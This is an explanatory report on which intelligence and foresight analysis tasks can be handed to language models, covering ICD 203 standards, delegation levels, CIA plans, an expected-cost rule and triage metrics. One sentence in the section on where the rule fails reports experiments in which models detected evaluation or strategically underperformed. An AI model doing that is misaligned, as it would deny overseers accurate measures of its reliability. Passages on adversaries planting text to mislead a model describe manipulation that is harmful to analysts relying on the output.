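# Delegating Intelligence and Foresight Analysis to Language Models: Which Tasks Can Be Handed Over and Which Must Stay with Human Analysts

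## What do intelligence and foresight analysts do, and what have they begun to delegate?

Intelligence analysts turn collected information about foreign governments, armed groups and other actors into assessments for the people who decide how to respond to them. Strategic foresight analysts study possible futures to inform present decisions, working in units run by ministries, companies and international bodies. Both groups read, sort and write a great deal, and both now have access to language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. Agencies and foresight units use these models to monitor reporting, extract facts from documents, sort material and draft text. How much of the work they can safely hand over depends on the task.

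Delegation here means giving a task to a model and using its output without redoing the work, though someone may check it. *AI and Expertise*, written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence itself as a delegation. In this account, decision-makers leave observing and interpreting to an intelligence service because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles. When a model reads reports for an analyst, it adds a further delegation, because the decision-maker relies on an analyst who relies on the model.

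### One question through an intelligence team

Suppose a defence minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state is preparing to close a strait to commercial shipping. The request usually becomes a requirement, a written statement of what the minister needs to know and by when. Somebody has to settle what "close" means, whether the period is six months or two years, and what the minister could do with the answer. This is called framing, which means choosing the question, its scope, the categories used and the explanations considered. Small choices at this stage affect the rest of the analysis. For example, a team that asks only about a naval blockade may never look at insurance premiums, which could rise enough to keep commercial ships out of the strait even if no warship left port.

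Collection comes next. Case officers question recruited sources with access to the naval ministry, satellites photograph the harbours, other units intercept communications, and somebody reads the local press and the notices to shipping. *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, 2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) applies across the US agencies, directs analysts to identify critical gaps in the information and work with collectors to fill them. For example, if nobody has reporting on the state's stock of sea mines, the analyst is supposed to notice and ask collectors for it.

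A small team receives far more material than it can read, so it first does triage, deciding which items an analyst will see and in what order. From the items that get through, the team extracts facts such as vessel names, dates, unit numbers, and who told whom about which order. Much of this work is clerical, but analysts also have to notice when two reports trace back to the same officer. If they count those reports as two independent sources, they will be more confident than the evidence allows.

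The analyst then has to explain the facts, and usually several explanations fit. Activity in the harbours could mean real preparation, a yearly exercise, a bluff aimed at some negotiation, or a nervous reaction to another navy's movements. A careful analyst considers which of these explanations each piece of evidence makes less likely. Minelayers taking on stores are consistent with all four, so they do little to narrow the choice. A quiet instruction to the state's own tankers to leave the area would be hard to explain if this were only an exercise. The admiral may also know when the satellite passes and have had the minelayers loaded in daylight so that they would be seen.

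The analyst eventually has to commit to key judgements, which are the main conclusions of an assessment, stated for the decision-maker. US products express likelihood in a fixed vocabulary, in which "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. Analysts describe the quality of the evidence in a separate sentence, because ICD 203 bars them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same one. Colleagues and managers review the draft, the service sends it out, and the minister comes back with another question.

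The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a document sent to a minister leaves out most of the hypotheses and source biases the analyst considered. Language models can make this worse. Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence, a software vendor, gives an example in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. An analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system knows what was left out, but the reviewer who reads the resulting synthesis does not. Suitor wants the customer's original question, the context of the sources, the evidence on both sides, the earlier judgements and the record of human review to accompany the work at every handover. As a vendor, he has an interest in recommending this, but his example holds regardless.

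### The standards a finished assessment must meet

Tradecraft standards are the rules by which an intelligence service judges whether analysis is sound. ICD 203 sets out five broad standards for US agencies. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must also meet nine tradecraft standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the underlying sources, data and methods.
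2. Express and explain the uncertainty attached to major judgements.
3. Distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternatives: identify and assess other plausible hypotheses.
5. Show why the matter is relevant to the customer and address its implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front.
7. Explain how the judgements have changed since earlier analysis, or that they have not.
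8. Make accurate judgements, including difficult ones that carry a risk of being wrong.
9. Use visual information where it makes the message clearer.

Each agency must also run a programme to evaluate its products against these standards.

A model can check a draft against some of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203 from the text alone, such as whether the draft puts its main message first or mixes terms from the two rows of the probability scale. Other checks, such as whether a source had a motive to lie or whether the alternatives in the text are the ones worth considering, depend on knowledge that may appear nowhere in the draft. For these, the model can confirm only that a paragraph on the subject exists. The directive dates from 2015 and has since been amended. Its tradecraft standards do not mention language models; a separate directive, ICD 505, deals with artificial intelligence.

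### From scattered signals to scenarios

A transport ministry's foresight unit might study the same strait, but it would ask how sea trade could change over the next twenty-five years. *Horizon Scanning* (Bengston, Mauno and Hujala, 2024), a guide for natural resource managers, divides the early part of such work into four steps.

The team begins with scoping and framing. It writes a guiding question and makes choices such as whether to look for anything that might matter or follow a known issue. It then searches widely for signs of change, tags each one and stores it in a database. Bengston and colleagues advise keeping entry forms short, because long ones wear out the scanners, and including fringe sources, because change often starts far from mainstream thinking. The scanners most want weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of a change that may later matter. The team then analyzes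 and synthesizes the signals by grouping them, ranking them by criteria such as credibility and impact, and working out what each might lead to. Finally, it puts the results into a form its audience can use and adjusts the scanning in response to the audience's feedback.

*Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes how a team at Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a government foresight unit, collects signals from obscure newsletters, social media posts, workshops and conversations with colleagues in other agencies. The team meets for an hour a week to discuss what the signals could mean, and often spends part of the meeting clustering them, which means grouping signals that may point to the same larger shift. Some clusters are obvious, while others seem a stretch until somebody proposes the link. For example, Americans attacking food delivery robots and Chinese customers booking personal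 trainers who come to their homes may both be evidence of which last-mile services people want. The clusters then lead to research projects or alerts to other teams.

They can also feed into scenarios, which are detailed accounts of different possible futures. A team typically picks the forces that matter most and whose direction is least certain, combines them into a few coherent stories, and asks how today's policy would fare in each. For the transport ministry, an Arctic route might be open for half the year in one story, while in another, regional trade blocs might ship much less across oceans. Neither story is a prediction, but each is useful if it leads the ministry to prepare for something it would otherwise have ignored.

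### Where the two kinds of work differ

Intelligence analysts work with secret sources and against people who want to mislead them, and both facts affect what they can delegate. Secret material has to stay on protected networks, which limits the models a service can use on it. ICD 203 lists possible denial and deception among the things an analyst must weigh when describing a source. An opponent who suspects that a machine does the first reading has a reason to plant text designed to mislead it. Foresight units face less of this risk, because few people are trying to deceive them about subjects such as delivery robots.

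Foresight poses a different difficulty because the outcome arrives late or never. After six months, the service can compare what it told the minister about the strait closing with what happened. Nobody can check a scenario for 2050 today, so it is hard to establish whether a model or a person is good at writing one.

This contrast between intelligence and foresight has exceptions. Government foresight teams also handle confidential papers, and ICD 203 calls for intelligence analysts to "imagine possible futures". Some intelligence questions, such as what a foreign leader intended, stay open for decades.

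### Language models, retrieval, agents and hallucinations

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, given its instructions, any documents supplied with them and the words it has already written. Developers first train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. This basic procedure does not include looking anything up. If an analyst asks who commands a certain naval base and supplies no documents, the model will usually produce a plausible name. The name may be right because it appeared many times in the training text, but it may also be wrong, and the sentence will read just as well.

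A hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact but that no source supports. The claim may happen to be true, but without a source an analyst cannot judge how much weight to give it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that models also generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

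Retrieval from a document store is a common remedy. Software splits an agency's documents into passages and indexes them, often by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages that best match it and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The answer can then cite its sources. This helps, but the search can miss an important passage, and the model can still misreport a passage it was given.

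An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as a database query, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops. An agent updating the file on the strait might run a dozen searches, open thirty reports, build a timeline and draft a paragraph before anyone checks its work. A wrong date from the second report can affect everything the agent does afterward, and the finished paragraph may not show where the error came from.

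### Four levels of delegation

How much a team has handed over depends on what people still do once the model has produced something. Four levels cover the range:

- The model suggests. A person does the task and may use or ignore the suggestion.
- The model acts and a person checks every output before anyone relies on it.
- The model acts and a person checks a sample of the outputs.
- The model acts alone.

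Each task has its own level of delegation. The same team could let a model translate press articles, checking only a sample, but limit it to suggestions on key judgements. Officials often promise that humans will stay "in the loop", but the phrase fits any of the first three levels, so it leaves unclear which one applies. The level can also drift in practice. A task isn't delegated if the model only makes suggestions and the analyst still does the work, but an analyst who accepts every suggestion unread has let the model act alone, even if the official procedure sets a different level.

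### What the CIA has announced

The most detailed public statement from a large intelligence service came from Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, on 9 April 2026. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation concerned with technology and national competition. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports him saying that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The number indicates little more than broad interest, since it does not separate small trials from tools in daily use. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, says the projects include data processing and language translation.

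Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the agency will build into its analytic platforms. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that this will happen within two years. The coworkers are meant to help with triage, flag trends for analysts to examine, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and help draft key judgements. The Decoder reports that people will still make the important decisions. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

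Ellis said the tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That assurance is easier to accept for editing and formatting than for key judgements, which state the conclusions of an analyst's thinking. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of a conclusion has to work backwards to find out whether it is right. Under the plan as described, the tool only makes suggestions. Whether that remains the case will depend on what analysts do with the drafts when they are short of time.

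The CIA's AI-generated report has drawn the most attention, and accounts of it differ. Semafor describes it as written "without human involvement" and The Decoder as "fully autonomous", while Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. Even the first two descriptions don't establish how much was delegated, because a person could have checked every line the model wrote before the report went out. The CIA has not said what the report was about, which model produced it, what sources it drew on, whether anyone reviewed it or who received it.

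It is unclear what kind of document the report was. In an intelligence service, a "report" can be a finished assessment or a write-up of what a single source said, for others to analyse. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended the speech, ties the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources, but the news accounts do not confirm this. If the post is right, the milestone may be more about writing up collected material than judging what it means, which would be a much smaller step.

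CIA director John Ratcliffe promised in a speech on 30 June to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" rather than wait for a risk-free approach, which he said does not exist (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". Both can be agency policy at once, but he did not say which tasks are open to experiment and which are reserved for people.

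Other US agencies are also adopting AI, though most public detail is second-hand. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA-built system that summarises open-source material, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network. It also mentions a June 2026 White House memo that told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, September 2026) describes the National Security Agency's interest in using AI for triage and a planned reorganisation of the agency that includes an AI centre. According to Semafor, the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, were already using AI in 2024.

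### What foresight practitioners report

Foresight units talk more freely about their methods than intelligence agencies do. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper written with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The two organisations ran the survey in mid-2025 and recruited respondents through the OECD's community of government foresight staff, the Forum's Global Foresight Network and the Dubai Future Foundation's network. Two-thirds of the respondents used AI in their foresight work.

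Among those users, 69 per cent applied AI to trend analysis or clustering, 63 per cent to scenario development and 60 per cent to horizon scanning. If two-thirds of the whole sample were users, then roughly 46, 42 and 40 per cent of all respondents, respectively, used AI for these tasks. The respondents belong to foresight networks and chose to answer, so the figures may not apply to the profession at large and are even less likely to apply to intelligence services. The figures are also more than a year old, and the models have improved a good deal since then.

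The World Economic Forum and the OECD place most users in a first stage, where AI gathers and summarises material that experts then develop further. This makes the work perhaps 10 to 15 per cent faster. A smaller group used AI to propose scenarios or challenge the team's own. Very few had built it into the whole process, with software that collects documents and detects signals automatically. In this report's terms, the first two groups delegate at the level of suggestion or of a full check, and only the last comes close to letting a model act on its own.

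Respondents' most common concern was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output, at 30 per cent of mentions, and some complained that checking hidden sources and logic turned the work into an audit. Only 27 per cent of the users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines. Of those with experience, 43 per cent called AI highly useful or essential. The survey asked people what they do and how useful they find AI, but did not measure whether it improved the clusters and scenarios.

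Horizon scanning has changed quickly, and practitioners disagree about AI's role in it. In early 2024 Bengston and colleagues described most scanning as manual or semi-automated and expected a shift towards full automation. The team at Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, writing in August 2026 and speaking for itself rather than for its government, has seen many other teams bring AI into their scanning but still prefers to find signals by hand. Tse argues that AI underrates recent or local signals because they barely appear in training data. This is one team's experience, not a test, and a model that searches live sources depends less on its training data. At the Centre, people do the searching and the experiments with AI focus mainly on analysing what they find, which reverses a common assumption about which part of the job is routine.

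## What makes an analytic task safe to delegate?

Writers on intelligence usually divide analysis into processing and judgement. Processing is work on the material, such as translating it, sorting it and extracting information, while judgement means deciding what the material shows. Most would give processing to models and leave judgement to people. They disagree about whether the boundary is fixed or moves as models improve, and whether anyone can draw it clearly.

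### Three views of the boundary

The idea of a fixed boundary between tasks for machines and tasks for humans is older than today's language models. Around 2020, *The Analytic Edge*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expected machines to take over some of analysts' tasks and leave them more time for high-level analysis. In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three writers with careers in human intelligence argue for the boundary from experience. They would manage a model like a human source, because both can be useful and fast but neither replaces human judgement. Two of them once ran well-placed sources whose reporting held up for months. The sources had learned what their handlers wanted to hear, and they filled gaps in their knowledge with inference that sounded as good as fact.

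That story is a reason to check a model's work, but it would lose force if a model proved reliable. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an article by practitioners in The Cipher Brief, gives a reason that would hold even if models improved. It accepts that models can reason fluently, but argues that the reasoning a model states may not be what produced its conclusion. If the conclusion turns out wrong, nobody can trace the fault. This is a better argument for a fixed boundary than accuracy is, though it partly applies to people too, since the article also says that analysts have often formed judgements by reflex and recorded them badly.

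Others expect the boundary to move. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, predicted that models would first take over routine tasks such as translation and databasing, and later apply tradecraft directly to policymakers' questions. At the time, some American and Australian managers banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. SCSP thought their concerns were justified given what models could then do, but urged them to plan for the models of three to five years later. Two years on, the CIA intends to have AI help draft key judgements. Adoption has therefore roughly followed SCSP's prediction, but that does not show that the models are accurate enough for the work.

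CIA director John Ratcliffe's promise to experiment and correct course fits this view. An agency can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices, and people are likely to notice a mistranslated ship's name but much less likely to notice a misread intention.

The risk of not delegating also matters. Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, calls for radical change in intelligence processes and warns that US agencies may otherwise become obsolete before they know it. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, had already warned of obsolescence in *Agile Analysis*, which proposed putting analysts, collectors, data engineers and software developers on the same team. If he is right, keeping work with people is riskier than it appears, but his warning is not evidence that a model would do the work well.

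The third view is that no clean boundary exists. *After the Intelligence Cycle* also supplies the main argument for this view, calling the separation of collection from analysis a fiction. Collectors constantly decide which information to credit and how heavily, which is already analysis. Suppose a model sorts the day's reporting on the strait and puts a port official's remark near the bottom because the source has a low grade. An analyst who never scrolls that far misses a piece of evidence because of sorting that looked like clerical work. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another *Studies in Intelligence* article, proposes that people and AI systems collect, analyse and disseminate at the same time, which would leave no separate stages to draw a boundary between. Even the usual definitions overlap. Debora Pfaff, in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, treats sensemaking as central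 to analysts' work and lists detecting patterns as its first part, a job that many agencies already give to software.

Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. These pressures rarely show up as immediate errors, so a manager who extends delegation whenever the error rate falls could miss them.

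The critics are right that a list of permitted stages is a poor guide to delegation, but tasks still differ in risk, since grading a source takes a good deal of judgement and copying a date takes almost none. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief respond by dividing the work within each task. The system flags items, and the analyst accepts the flag, challenges it or adds context. This only works if analysts really examine the flags, and the practitioners acknowledge that their approach does not yet have a long track record.

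Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from no help to a machine that acts without consulting anyone. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the people who remain, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its failures. Their scheme treats the stages as separable, which is open to the objection above. But it lets designers decide how far to automate each piece of work, rather than just whether to automate.

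### Testing a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, deals mainly with AI agents that assign work to one another or to people. Its framework is a proposal and is not specific to intelligence analysis, but several of the characteristics apply there too.

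A task is easier to delegate when it has a right answer that somebody can establish. A notice to shipping gives a specific date, so a team can test a model on a few hundred old notices before relying on it. The writers with human-intelligence careers advise asking about a model's track record on the specific type of task, which can exist only if someone can check the answers. Translation largely qualifies. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes a National Security Agency programme that automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. A linguist can check a sample of those translations. Clusters of weak signals can't be checked in the same way, because sensible people may group the same signals differently. There may well be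 a right answer about what a foreign government intends, but the intelligence service cannot look it up.

Checking the output also has to take less effort than doing the work. An analyst can confirm a date in seconds if the output links to the right passage. But an analyst who checks a summary of forty reports for omissions has to read all forty, and could have written the summary in that time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that strict monitoring of high-consequence tasks can make using a person cheaper than delegating to a model. For a short, predictable and unimportant task, arranging and verifying the delegation may also take more effort than the task is worth.

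The harm an undetected error can do depends on how the output is used. A wrong date in a background paragraph is embarrassing, but a wrong date for when a neighbouring state told its tankers to leave could make a yearly exercise look like preparation for a blockade. A team therefore cannot assume that extraction is low-risk in every case.

A task is also safer to delegate if someone can undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. An analyst can restore a report that a model put in the wrong folder, provided the software kept it, but nobody can take back a warning after a minister has moved warships in response. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence* claims that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If so, those agencies have given up the last point at which errors are easy to correct.

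Models are also prone to repeating a mistake. A model with a faulty instruction may misread every report that shares a format, whereas a tired analyst may misread one report and get the next one right. One advantage is that a team that finds the fault can correct the instruction and rerun the whole batch.

Finally, an opponent may be able to manipulate the model's output by obtaining a similar model, testing different wordings on it and planting the one that works. Opponents deceive human analysts too, but they can't practise on a copy of the analyst first. They would gain little from manipulating a task like extracting the date from a public notice, but much more from manipulating how sources are ranked.

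When a task fails some of these tests, a team can try splitting it. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", which allows delegation only where someone can verify the outcome precisely and keeps dividing a task until its parts meet that condition. The question about the strait can be split into parts such as which minelayers took on stores, when last year's exercise began and how many of the state's tankers changed course. A model can gather these facts and an analyst can check them. Weighing them against the possible explanations is harder to divide, and someone still has to decide how to split the question.

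Splitting a task also creates more chances for error. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 18 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger in long chains of agents, where each agent complies with any request that its safety filters allow and a small misunderstanding at the start passes down the whole chain.

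Delegation does not always require easy verification. Martin says decision-makers delegate to intelligence services, yet a minister cannot check an assessment by repeating the work and relies instead on the service's standards, its record and the officials who answer for it. Tomašev and colleagues say more generally that a hard-to-verify task needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A model would have to earn that trust through its record, but a record is hardest to compile for tasks that are hard to verify.

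### An expected-cost rule

A team can combine several of these tests in one comparison. Let c be the cost of doing the task and p the error rate, with m standing for the model and h for the human. Let v be the cost of checking the model's output, d the share of its errors that the check catches, and L the loss from each error that gets through. The team should delegate when

c_m + v + p_m(1 − d)L < c_h + p_h·L

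The left side is the cost of running the model and checking its output, plus the expected loss from any remaining errors. The right side is the cost of the person's work plus the expected loss from their errors. All the terms must be in the same unit, such as pounds.

The following two cases are invented, and so are all their numbers.

| | Extracting a date | Judging intent |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost, c_h | 4 | 2,000 |
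| Human error rate, p_h | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Model cost, c_m | 0.05 | 5 |
| Model error rate, p_m | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Cost of checking, v | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Share of errors caught, d | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss per uncaught error, L | 20 | 100,000 |
| **Expected cost with the human** | **4.6** | **22,000** |
| **Expected cost with the model** | **0.75** | **25,505** |

For the date, the total is 0.05 + 0.5 + (0.02 × 0.5 × 20) = 0.75 with the model and 4 + (0.03 × 20) = 4.6 with a human, so the team should delegate. But checking every date is not worthwhile, because each check adds 0.5 to the total and prevents an expected loss of only 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2. In general, a check is worthwhile only when v is less than p_m × d × L, which here requires the loss from a wrong date to exceed 50. For ordinary dates the team could check a sample instead. It should not stop checking altogether, because it could then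 not tell whether the error rate was still 2 per cent.

For intent, the total is 5 + 1,500 + (0.3 × 0.8 × 100,000) = 25,505 for the model and 2,000 + (0.2 × 100,000) = 22,000 for the human, so the team should keep the task. The model's labour is almost free, but this hardly matters when the expected losses are 24,000 for the model and 20,000 for the human.

The second answer is fragile because it reverses once the model's error rate falls below about 0.256, which is still worse than the human's 0.2. Delegation can be the better choice despite the higher error rate because the rule assumes that a reviewer removes a fifth of the model's errors and that nobody reviews the human's work. In practice, services review people's drafts too. If the human's work gets the same review at the same cost, its expected cost drops to 2,000 + 1,500 + (0.2 × 0.8 × 100,000) = 19,500, and the model's error rate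 would have to fall below about 0.225 for delegation to be the better choice. A trial that compares a reviewed model with an unreviewed analyst will therefore be biased toward the model.

SCSP suggested that agencies might be able to make analytic review more efficient because it contains so much human redundancy. Some of that redundancy may be waste, but the rest helps determine d, so cutting it would let more of the model's errors through.

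Higher stakes can favour either the model or the human. As L grows, the cost of labour matters less, and the choice depends increasingly on whether the model's error rate after checking, p_m(1 − d), is lower than the person's, p_h. If it were lower, higher stakes would strengthen the case for delegation. The rule has no term for considerations such as tracing faults, so an argument for keeping judgement with people regardless of performance has to be made separately.

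It has no term for time either, though a team could add the cost of delay to c_h. Sherman Kent, who helped found modern American intelligence analysis, considered analysis useless if it arrived too late, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. A team could also add a cost for the skills analysts lose when they stop doing a task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a decision to delegate may take preserving human skills into account.

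### Where the rule fails

The rule needs an error rate, and nobody has a good one for rare judgements. Suppose a service tests a model on twenty past questions about foreign intentions and finds six wrong answers. The observed error rate is 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. The rule's answer changes at a point only 4.4 percentage points from 30 per cent, and the service would need roughly 400 comparable cases to reduce the margin of error to that size. At ten such judgements a year, this would take forty years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

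Even a large test might not show how a model performs in everyday use. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated or strategically performed worse than they could. The human error rate is no better known, because intelligence services have rarely kept the records needed to calculate it. Of the uncertain terms, d is the easiest to measure, since a manager can plant known errors among the items a reviewer checks and count how many the reviewer catches.

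A team can avoid some of this difficulty by first working out how high the error rate must be before delegation stops being worthwhile. In the date example, that threshold is about 40 per cent, and even a small sample would reveal an error rate that high, so the team can decide without a precise estimate. In the intent example, a difference of a few percentage points would change the decision, and no realistic test could detect it, so the calculation cannot justify handing the task over.

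Errors with a shared cause can do more harm than the same expected number of independent errors. Suppose a model extracts 10,000 dates with a 2 per cent error rate before anyone checks them. If the errors are independent, about 200 wrong dates will be scattered through the files, and analysts will often notice when one conflicts with its neighbours. If there is instead a 2 per cent chance that a single fault corrupts all 10,000 dates, the expected number of errors is still 200, so the rule gives the same answer for the same d and L. But the team could lose the whole timeline, and the wrong dates may agree closely enough to seem to confirm one another, so the loss could be far more than 10,000 times the loss from one error.

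The same thing can happen with second opinions. If two analysts each have a 30 per cent chance of misjudging an intention, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 9 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same model, that figure could be as high as 30 per cent. A reviewer who uses that model to check the draft may also miss the draft's errors, which lowers d. Tomašev and colleagues warn that failures become more correlated when too much work goes to too few kinds of delegate. People share errors too, and the US agencies adopted common tradecraft standards partly because of their flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. But agencies that once reached their conclusions separately add a new common cause of error when they all buy the same model.

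An opponent who finds wording that reliably misleads the model undermines the calculation more directly. An error rate from ordinary reporting covers only material that nobody wrote to deceive the model, and the error rate for the opponent's wording could be close to 100 per cent. The opponent can also save that wording for the week when a mistake would do the most damage, so p_m and L rise together.

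## Can a model decide which reports an analyst sees?

Triage is an attractive task to delegate because most incoming reports do not matter. But its worst error is discarding a report that does matter, which an analyst cannot see, whereas a wrong date extracted by a model stays in the file, where an analyst may notice it. In the expected-cost rule, the share of errors that a check catches is therefore close to zero for missed reports, however carefully the analyst reads the ones that get through.

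### From requirement to queue

Monitoring starts from a standing requirement, a written description of what the team wants to hear about until further notice. For the strait, it might cover any sign that the neighbouring state is preparing to stop or hinder commercial ships. Software collects new items from news sites, official notices, social media or the agency's own reporting, and passes each to a language model with the requirement. The model returns a relevance score, perhaps from 1 to 5. The team sets a threshold, and items that reach it join a queue for the analyst, with the highest scores on top. The software files or deletes the rest.

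EpiWatch, an outbreak-monitoring system from the University of New South Wales, collects media stories, official reports and social media posts in many languages. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*, it uses prioritisation algorithms and language models to pick out signs of an epidemic.

Two measures describe how well such a system sorts. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the system flags. Suppose 100 relevant items arrive and the system flags 80 of them along with 120 irrelevant ones. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 40 per cent.

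Moving the threshold usually improves either precision or recall and worsens the other. *SESR-Eval* (2025) tested models that screen papers for systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question. As the threshold rose, precision climbed from 0.12 to 0.50 and recall fell. *SESR-Eval* suggests aiming for recall above 0.95 with precision around 0.50, because a researcher can discard an irrelevant paper more easily than recover a missing one. The same reasoning applies to intelligence, although precision of 0.50 is very hard to reach when relevant items are rare.

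### Fifty relevant items among 50,000

Imagine that 50,000 items arrive each day and 50 of them matter. The model has 96 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, meaning that it flags 2 per cent of the irrelevant items. One day then looks like this:

| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 999 | 1,047 |
| Discarded | 2 | 48,951 | 48,953 |
| **Total** | **50** | **49,950** | **50,000** |

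The analyst gets 48 of the 50 items that matter but has to find them among 1,047, so precision is below 5 per cent. At thirty seconds an item, reading the queue takes almost nine hours, compared with 417 hours for reading everything. Lowering the false-alarm rate would reduce the workload most. At 0.2 per cent, the queue would shrink to about 148 items and still contain the same 48.

Precision is low because irrelevant items outnumber relevant ones by 999 to 1. On a test set split evenly between the two, the same model would have a precision of 98 per cent. A monitoring team can predict the length of its queue only from a test with a realistic mix of items, so buyers should ask what mix a vendor used. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* describes both kinds of test, with models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers chose their prompts on a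 balanced set of 800 abstracts, where the best precision was 0.927, and then tested the best combinations on 119,695 results from realistic searches.

The error rates in the example are invented, but researchers have reported similar ones. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a workflow called otto-SR, which screened 32,357 citations with 96.7 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent. Graduate-level researchers had 81.7 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 1.9 per cent. At those rates, people would miss about nine of the 50 items that matter each day, and the model would miss about two. This is a good argument for delegating triage where the criteria are fixed. The results may not carry over to intelligence work, however, because systematic reviewers define eligibility in advance and medical researchers do not write abstracts to evade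 screening.

### Measuring what the model throws away

If someone reads a random sample of the discarded items and finds nothing relevant, that is weak evidence that the model is working well, because the sample would usually contain nothing relevant even if the model were much worse. In the example, 2 of the 48,953 discarded items are relevant, so someone who read a sample of 1,000 each day would find neither of them on roughly 24 days out of 25. If recall fell to 50 per cent, the model would discard 25 relevant items a day, and a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 60 per cent of the time.

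The team can instead plant items whose relevance it already knows. It might take old reports that analysts judged important, change the names and dates, and feed five of them into the stream each working day. After a month it has 100 results. If the model flagged 96, its recall on such items is probably between 90 and 98 per cent. The team needs a separate register of the planted items so that nobody briefs the minister on one by mistake. It should also hide them from whoever writes the model's instructions, who might otherwise tune the instructions to pass the test.

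Planted items measure recall only for the kinds of report somebody thought to plant. A set of only English-language press stories does not measure recall for short, non-English notices in a port authority's bulletin. The planted items should therefore vary in language, length, format and source, and some should mention the subject only in passing.

Two other checks can supplement them. Reading items that scored just below the threshold will turn up more misses than reading at random, although it will never find a report the model scored 1 out of 5. The team can also run two different systems and compare their results. Suppose systems A and B each find 40 relevant items and 32 appear on both lists. B found 80 per cent of A's items, so if it also found 80 per cent of all relevant items, there are about 50 in total. The two systems found 48 between them, so they missed about two. If A and B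 tend to overlook the same items, as similar models may, the true number of misses is higher.

### Tests on threat reports, news and security alerts

The closest public test to an intelligence team's triage is Microsoft's *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, March 2026). It draws on the daily work of the company's own threat-intelligence analysts, who turn public reporting on cyberattacks into assessments for customers. The benchmark covers triage, the search for further material and drafting. The triage test used 488 articles that experts had already assessed. A model had to accept or reject each article, depending on whether it gave usable information about a threat, and then give each accepted article a priority from 1 to 5.

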